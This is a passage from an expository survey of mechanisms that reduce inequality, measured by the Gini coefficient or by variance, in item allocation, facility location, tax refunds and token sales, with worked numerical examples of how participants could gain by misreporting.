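| Ann gets the book, Bob the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann gets the lamp, Bob the book | 2 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Ann gets both | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

If both are honest, the mechanism chooses the first row and each gets the item they like less. If Ann instead claims that the book is worth 0.5 and the lamp 3, giving her the lamp and Bob the book appears to give each of them a utility of 3, so the mechanism chooses that allocation. Their true utilities are then 2 and 3, so Ann's lie makes both of them better off. Bob could have achieved the same result by claiming that the book is worth 2 and the lamp 0.5.

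However, these lies fail if both tell them at once. The first row then seems to give each of them 0.5 and the second row 3 and 2, so the mechanism returns to the first row.

Lies can also do harm. Suppose the book is worth 3 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and the lamp is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob. If both report honestly, Ann gets the lamp and Bob gets the book, so their utilities are 2 and 4. If Ann claims that the book is worth 1 and the lamp 0.5, the mechanism gives Ann the book and Bob the lamp, because both then appear to get a utility of 1. Ann's true utility rises from 2 to 3, Bob's falls from 4 to 1, and the true Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

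With two recipients the Gini coefficient equals the standard deviation of shares, so all of this applies to both measures.

### How much utility is lost?

An allocation with the lowest Gini coefficient can also be inefficient, as in the first example, where both people prefer the second row. Aleksandrov and colleagues prove that the loss of efficiency has no upper limit. Suppose the book is worth 0.01 to Ann and 1.99 to Bob, and the lamp is worth 0.99 to Ann and 0.01 to Bob. Minimising the Gini coefficient gives Ann the book and Bob the lamp, so each gets a utility of 0.01. Swapping the items would multiply total utility by 149 and the worse-off person's utility by 99, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes both ratios larger. The conflict disappears if everyone agrees on what each item is worth, because every allocation is then efficient.

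These are worst cases, so Aleksandrov and colleagues also ran simulations. Up to 100 items arrived one at a time, and five people valued them at random. One rule gave each item to whoever would keep the Gini coefficient lowest. Another minimised envy, measured by how much more people valued others' bundles than their own. With 100 items, the Gini coefficient under the Gini rule was about half that under the envy rule. But the envy rule achieved nearly 70 per cent of the highest possible total utility, twice as much as the Gini rule. The worst-off person had about 95 per cent of the best possible minimum under the envy rule and about 52 per cent under the Gini rule. This is probably because the Gini rule tends to give items to people who value them little, which keeps utilities close together and low. The simulations used honest reports, so they measure only the effect of the objective itself.

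### Placing a facility

Walsh shows that no strategy-proof mechanism for placing facilities on a street of length 1 can come close to the lowest possible Gini coefficient, when each person's utility is 1 minus their distance from the nearest facility.

No strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a Gini coefficient of at most r times the lowest possible one, however large r is. When the lowest possible coefficient is 0, r times it is also 0, so a mechanism with this guarantee would have to achieve 0. If two people live at 0 and 1/2, it would have to put the facility at 1/4, the only place equally far from both. If they live at 0 and 1, it would have to choose 1/2. The person at 1/2 in the first case could then claim to live at 1 and move the facility to 1/2, where they actually live, so the mechanism would not be strategy-proof.

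Choosing the location by lottery doesn't help, because a bounded ratio would still require the equalising location to be chosen every time. The proof requires only that the measure be zero when utilities are equal and positive otherwise, so it also applies to the standard deviation.

Walsh responds by maximising 1 − G instead of minimising G. The two objectives have the same optimum, but the ratios behave differently. If the best possible G is 0 and a mechanism produces 0.1, the ratio of the Gini coefficients is infinite, while the ratio of 1 to 0.9 is only 1.11. Several simple strategy-proof rules then have bounded ratios:

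| Rule | Location | Walsh's ratio for 1 − G | A bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | The leftmost person | n | One person at 0, everyone else at 1 |
| Median | The median person | 2 | Half the people at each end |
| Middle-or-nearest | The middle if people live on both sides of it, otherwise the person nearest the middle | 6/5 | One person at 0, one at 1/2 |
| Endpoints (two facilities) | The leftmost and rightmost people | 35/29 | One person at each end, three in the middle |
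| Truncated endpoints (two facilities) | As above, but moved in to 1/4 and 3/4 if those people live further out | 15/14 | People at 0, 1/2 and 3/4 |

In the bad case for the leftmost rule, one person has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so 1 − G is 1/n. A facility in the middle would give everyone 0.5, so 1 − G would be 1.

The last three ratios are slightly too low because Walsh's worst cases have as few people as possible living next to a facility. Suppose three people live at 0 and two at 1/2. The middle-or-nearest rule puts the facility at 1/2, which gives utilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 and a Gini coefficient of 6/35. A facility at 1/4 would make the coefficient zero, so the ratio is 35/29, or about 1.207, instead of 1.2. In general, if a fraction p of the people have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0.5, then G = p(1 − p)/(1 + p). This is largest when p = √2 − 1, which gives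 a ratio of (1 + √2)/2, also about 1.207. That is the true limit for both the middle-or-nearest rule and the endpoint rule. The same calculation gives about 1.077 for truncated endpoints, compared with Walsh's 1.071.

Even so, the middle-or-nearest rule is very close to the best possible. Walsh proves that no deterministic rule that is anonymous, Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof can guarantee a ratio below 6/5. By a theorem of Hervé Moulin's, every such rule for two people chooses the middle one of three points: the two reported locations and some fixed point a. Suppose a is at most 1/2 and the two people live at a and 1. The facility goes to a, their utilities are 1 and a, and

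1 − G = (1 + 3a)/(2 + 2a),

which is at most 5/6. A facility halfway between them would have made 1 − G equal to 1, so the ratio is at least 6/5. If a is more than 1/2, the mirror image of this argument applies.

For two facilities, Walsh's lower bound is 30/29. With one facility, a lottery might do better than 6/5, but no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 8/7. One well-known lottery puts the facility at the leftmost person's location a quarter of the time, at the rightmost person's a quarter of the time, and halfway between them otherwise. Its ratio is at least 4/3, which is worse than the middle-or-nearest rule's, because it chooses one of the two extreme locations half the time.

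### What the change of objective gives up

Even a ratio as low as 6/5 allows a Gini coefficient of 0.17 when perfect equality is possible. For example, people at 0 and 1/2 get utilities of 0.5 and 1 under the middle-or-nearest rule.

A rule that ignores reports and always builds the facility in the middle has the same guarantee. It gives everyone a utility between 0.5 and 1, so its Gini coefficient is never more than 0.172. Walsh excludes this rule by requiring that the facility be built at any location everyone reports. The good ratio therefore comes more from the narrow range of possible utilities than from how the rule uses people's reports.

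The ratio also depends on the constant from which distance is subtracted to give utility. If that constant were 2 instead of 1, the people at 0 and 1/2 would have utilities of 1.5 and 2, and the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 1.08, although nobody's distance would change. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the standard deviation. Under the middle-or-nearest rule, the standard deviation is never more than 0.25, since no two utilities differ by more than 0.5. A limit of this kind seems more informative than a ratio.

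A rule with a better worst case can still do worse in a particular case. If nine people live at 0 and one at 1/2, the median rule builds at 0 and the middle-or-nearest rule builds at 1/2. The median rule gives the lower Gini coefficient (0.05 against 0.08) and the shorter total travel distance (0.5 against 4.5).

### Returning the revenue from a tax

The designer can also use payments to reduce inequality. In *Implementing Efficiency with Equality*, Bandhu and Lahkar (2025) study a very large population that shares a common resource, such as a fishery. Total output depends on total effort, and each person's share of it is proportional to their own effort. When one person works harder, the return on everyone else's effort falls. People ignore this effect, so they work too much.

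In the paper's numerical example, total output is 10√A, where A is average effort. An effort of x costs x² for the 20 per cent of people with low costs, 2x² for the 30 per cent with medium costs and 3x² for the other half. Nobody else can observe a person's type. If each unit of effort is taxed at the harm it does to others, which is 4.59 at the efficient level, people choose the efficient amounts of 2.30 for the low-cost type, 1.15 for the medium-cost type and 0.77 for the high-cost type.

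The tax raises 5.45 per person, which the planner returns. Equal refunds would reduce inequality, but larger refunds for people with higher costs would reduce it further. The planner must set the refunds so that nobody gains by claiming to be another type.

This limit rules out perfect equality. A low-cost person who claimed to have medium costs would have to exert 1.148 units of effort, which would cost them 1.32 instead of the 2.64 it costs a medium-cost person. Lying would therefore always leave them 1.32 better off than medium-cost people, so the planner has to give them at least that much more than medium-cost people get if they are to report truthfully. By the same reasoning, medium-cost people must get at least 0.59 more than high-cost people.

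The refunds that minimise the Gini coefficient make both gaps exactly this large. Since the average payoff at the efficient state is 8.17, the high-cost type gets

8.17 − 0.3 × 0.59 − 0.2 × (1.32 + 0.59) = 7.61.

The refunds are 4.25, 5.56 and 5.86 for the low-, medium- and high-cost types. After tax and refund, a low-cost person pays a net 6.29, a medium-cost person receives 0.29 and a high-cost person receives 2.34. The planner can announce these net amounts directly, so that each person makes or receives a single payment.

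The table compares this scheme with some alternatives:

| Scheme | Low-cost payoff | Medium-cost payoff | High-cost payoff | Average | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 13.28 | 6.64 | 4.43 | 6.86 | 0.235 |
| Tax with equal refunds | 10.71 | 8.08 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 0.078 |
| Tax with Gini-minimising refunds | 9.51 | 8.20 | 7.61 | 8.17 | 0.044 |
| Highest possible minimum payoff | 8.92 | 8.10 | 7.73 | 8.08 | 0.028 |
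| Only low-cost people work | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 | 0 |

At the efficient effort levels, the Gini-minimising refunds also give the worst-off (high-cost) type as much as possible. Every other set of refunds that keeps people honest and balances the budget has the same average payoff but a wider gap between at least two types, so the high-cost type gets less. Bandhu and Lahkar's proof shows that the poorest groups together always have more under this scheme than under the alternatives, so it Lorenz-dominates them. A planner who minimised the standard deviation would therefore choose the same refunds.

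The Rawlsian outcome is different, because it has the highest minimum payoff of all outcomes, including inefficient ones. In the fourth row, the planner lowers the medium- and high-cost types' effort to 0.91 and 0.61. This makes pretending to be one of these types less attractive, because having lower costs is a smaller advantage when less effort is required. The two gaps shrink to 0.83 and 0.37. The average payoff falls by 0.09, but high-cost people gain 0.12.

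Continuing in this direction leads to levelling down. If the medium- and high-cost types did almost no work, a low-cost person would gain almost nothing by imitating them, and the planner could make all payoffs nearly equal, at about 5.95 (last row). A planner who minimised the Gini coefficient without requiring efficiency would choose this outcome, although even high-cost people get more under either refund scheme.

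The planner doesn't need to know how many people there are of each type, because the mechanism calculates effort levels and payments from the reports. Honesty is a best response whatever others report. However, the planner must know the possible cost functions and be able to enforce the assigned effort levels. The incentive to be honest is also weak, since low-cost people do equally well by claiming medium costs. Equal refunds make honesty strictly better, so a cautious planner might choose refunds slightly closer to equal.

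Everyone's payoff is positive, so everyone prefers taking part to getting nothing. But the tax lowers low-cost people's payoff from 13.28 to 9.51, so they would probably oppose it.

The result also requires a population so large that no single report affects the totals. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that a mechanism for a small group generally cannot be efficient, strategy-proof and budget-balanced at once. Bandhu and Lahkar conjecture that the budget surplus or deficit shrinks to zero as the population grows. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) applies a similar idea to roads, using refunds of toll revenue to minimise the Gini coefficient of incomes.

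### A cap on inequality in token sales

*Gini Index based Initial Coin Offering Mechanism* (Guo, Wang and Sakurai, 2020) uses the Gini coefficient as a constraint. An initial coin offering is a sale of new cryptocurrency tokens to raise money for a project. A few large investors, known as whales, often buy most of the tokens. In the 2017 sale by Gnosis, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.92, the top 5 per cent of buyers invested 78 per cent of the money and the bottom 64 per cent invested 4 per cent.

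Each bidder reports only a budget. The mechanism raises the price of the tokens to the highest level at which they can all be sold without exceeding a chosen Gini coefficient. At each price, the most equal allocation lets everyone spend up to their budget or a common limit, whichever is lower, much as the uniform rule does with preferred amounts.

Suppose four bidders have budgets of 10, 20, 30 and 100, and the Gini coefficient may not exceed 0.25. With a common spending limit of 40, they spend 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the coefficient is exactly 0.25. The sale raises 100 instead of the 160 it would raise without the limit.

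The designer can also let the mechanism exclude the smallest bidders from both the sale and the inequality calculation. Guo and colleagues argue that people who get nothing are no different from people who never joined the sale, and that one tiny budget could otherwise hold down revenue. But exclusion can defeat the purpose of the cap. If the mechanism may drop the bidder with 10, the others can spend 20, 30 and 62, which raises 112. The Gini coefficient is then 0.25 among the three winners but 0.44 among all four bidders, which is the same as with no cap.

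The mechanism isn't strategy-proof. If it must include all four bidders and the smallest bidder raises their reported budget from 10 to 11, the common limit rises from 40 to 42 and the price of the whole stock rises from 100 to 103. If that bidder thinks the stock is worth 120, they would rather report 9 than 10, because this lowers the price to 97 and increases their gain from taking part from 2 to 2.13.

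In a large sale, few people have a reason to do this. A bidder should report zero if the tokens would cost more than they are worth to them even without their own bid. Guo and colleagues prove that a bidder should report their full budget if they value the tokens at more than

price/(1 − a(g + 3)/(1 − g)),

where g is the cap on the Gini coefficient, a is the share of the tokens the bidder would get, and the price is what they would face after reporting the full budget. With g = 0.6, someone who would get 0.1 per cent of the tokens should report their full budget if the tokens are worth at least 0.9 per cent more to them than the price. Only bidders whose valuations fall between these two conditions need to calculate.

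Guo and colleagues tested the mechanism with data from five sales that had used descending-price auctions. They treated the price at which each buyer entered as that buyer's valuation, and added an equal number of simulated bidders with lower valuations. With a cap of 0.6, only 29 of about 24,000 bidders needed a more complicated strategy than reporting zero or their full budget. In the approximate equilibrium they calculated, no bidder could gain more than 0.15 per cent of their budget by changing their report. Revenue was within 0.05 per cent of what a seller who knew everyone's valuations and budgets could have raised under the same cap. This comparison excludes the revenue lost by imposing the cap, which was 60 out of 160 in the four-bidder example.

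The cap of 0.6 also allowed more inequality than the figure suggests, because the mechanism could exclude up to half of the bidders. With half excluded, the Gini coefficient among all bidders could reach 0.8. The mechanism depends on identity checks, because otherwise a bidder with a large budget could split it among several accounts.

### Mechanisms that target the variance

Mechanisms that target the variance of what people get are harder to find. The standard method for getting honest reports, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, chooses the allocation with the highest total utility. It sets each person's payment so that their own utility plus the payment equals total utility, apart from a term they cannot influence. Everyone then wants to make total utility as high as possible, which they do by reporting honestly. If the designer maximises something else, such as total utility minus a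 penalty for variance, these payments no longer align people's interests with the designer's.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation*, show that a small fairness penalty can be compatible with truthful reporting. They sum z − εf(z) over all recipients, where z is a person's utility before payments, f rises at an increasing rate, and ε sets the weight on fairness. If f(z) = z², each term has the same form as the quadratic utility function behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, so for a given mean the designer again wants the lowest possible variance.

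When ε is zero and each person has a finite number of possible types, lying usually makes people strictly worse off. A small enough ε changes the allocation too little to remove this loss, so suitable payments still exist. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove this for strategy-proof mechanisms when each person has only two possible types. With more types, they use a weaker condition, under which honesty is best on average if everyone else is honest. In a numerical example, their mechanism lowers the Gini coefficient of utilities and the variance of the taxes. The objective doesn't include the taxes, so people's positions after paying could still be quite unequal.

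Other work studies variances that do not measure how unequally people end up. Finster and colleagues cite a result that the AGV mechanism balances the budget with the lowest total variance of payments. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues studied lotteries over facility locations and how much the location varies from one draw to the next.

### Target, constraint or tie-breaker?

Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest using the Gini coefficient as a tie-breaker, choosing the efficient allocation with the lowest coefficient. This avoids levelling down but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the second example with the book and the lamp, the allocations with utilities of (2, 4) and (3, 1) are both efficient. The allocation that Ann's false report leads to is also efficient according to the reports, so her lie works just as well under the tie-breaker.

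Bandhu and Lahkar avoid this by first requiring an efficient outcome and payments that lead people to report truthfully, and then minimising inequality. The designer has to accept some inequality, but knows that the calculated payoffs are the true ones.

A constraint works best when it applies to something the designer can count. The cap in a token sale applies to tokens, so nobody can satisfy it by lying about utility. Misreporting a budget can still benefit bidders, but mainly those whose reports noticeably change the price. Vehicle licences, which many large cities ration, are also easy to count. *Simple and (Approximately) Optimal Mechanism in Efficiency and Equality Tradeoff* proposes a truthful mechanism for such cases that divides applicants into two groups.

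An inequality index can also be given a limited weight in the objective. *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy* (2018), for example, minimises total travel delay plus λ times the Gini coefficient. Sinha and Anastasopoulos's result suggests that honesty is easier to maintain when this weight is small. With no weight on inequality, the usual payments make honesty optimal, and each increase in the weight reduces the margin by which lying is worse. When inequality is the only objective, there is no such margin, and in Walsh's street a single false address is enough to move the facility.
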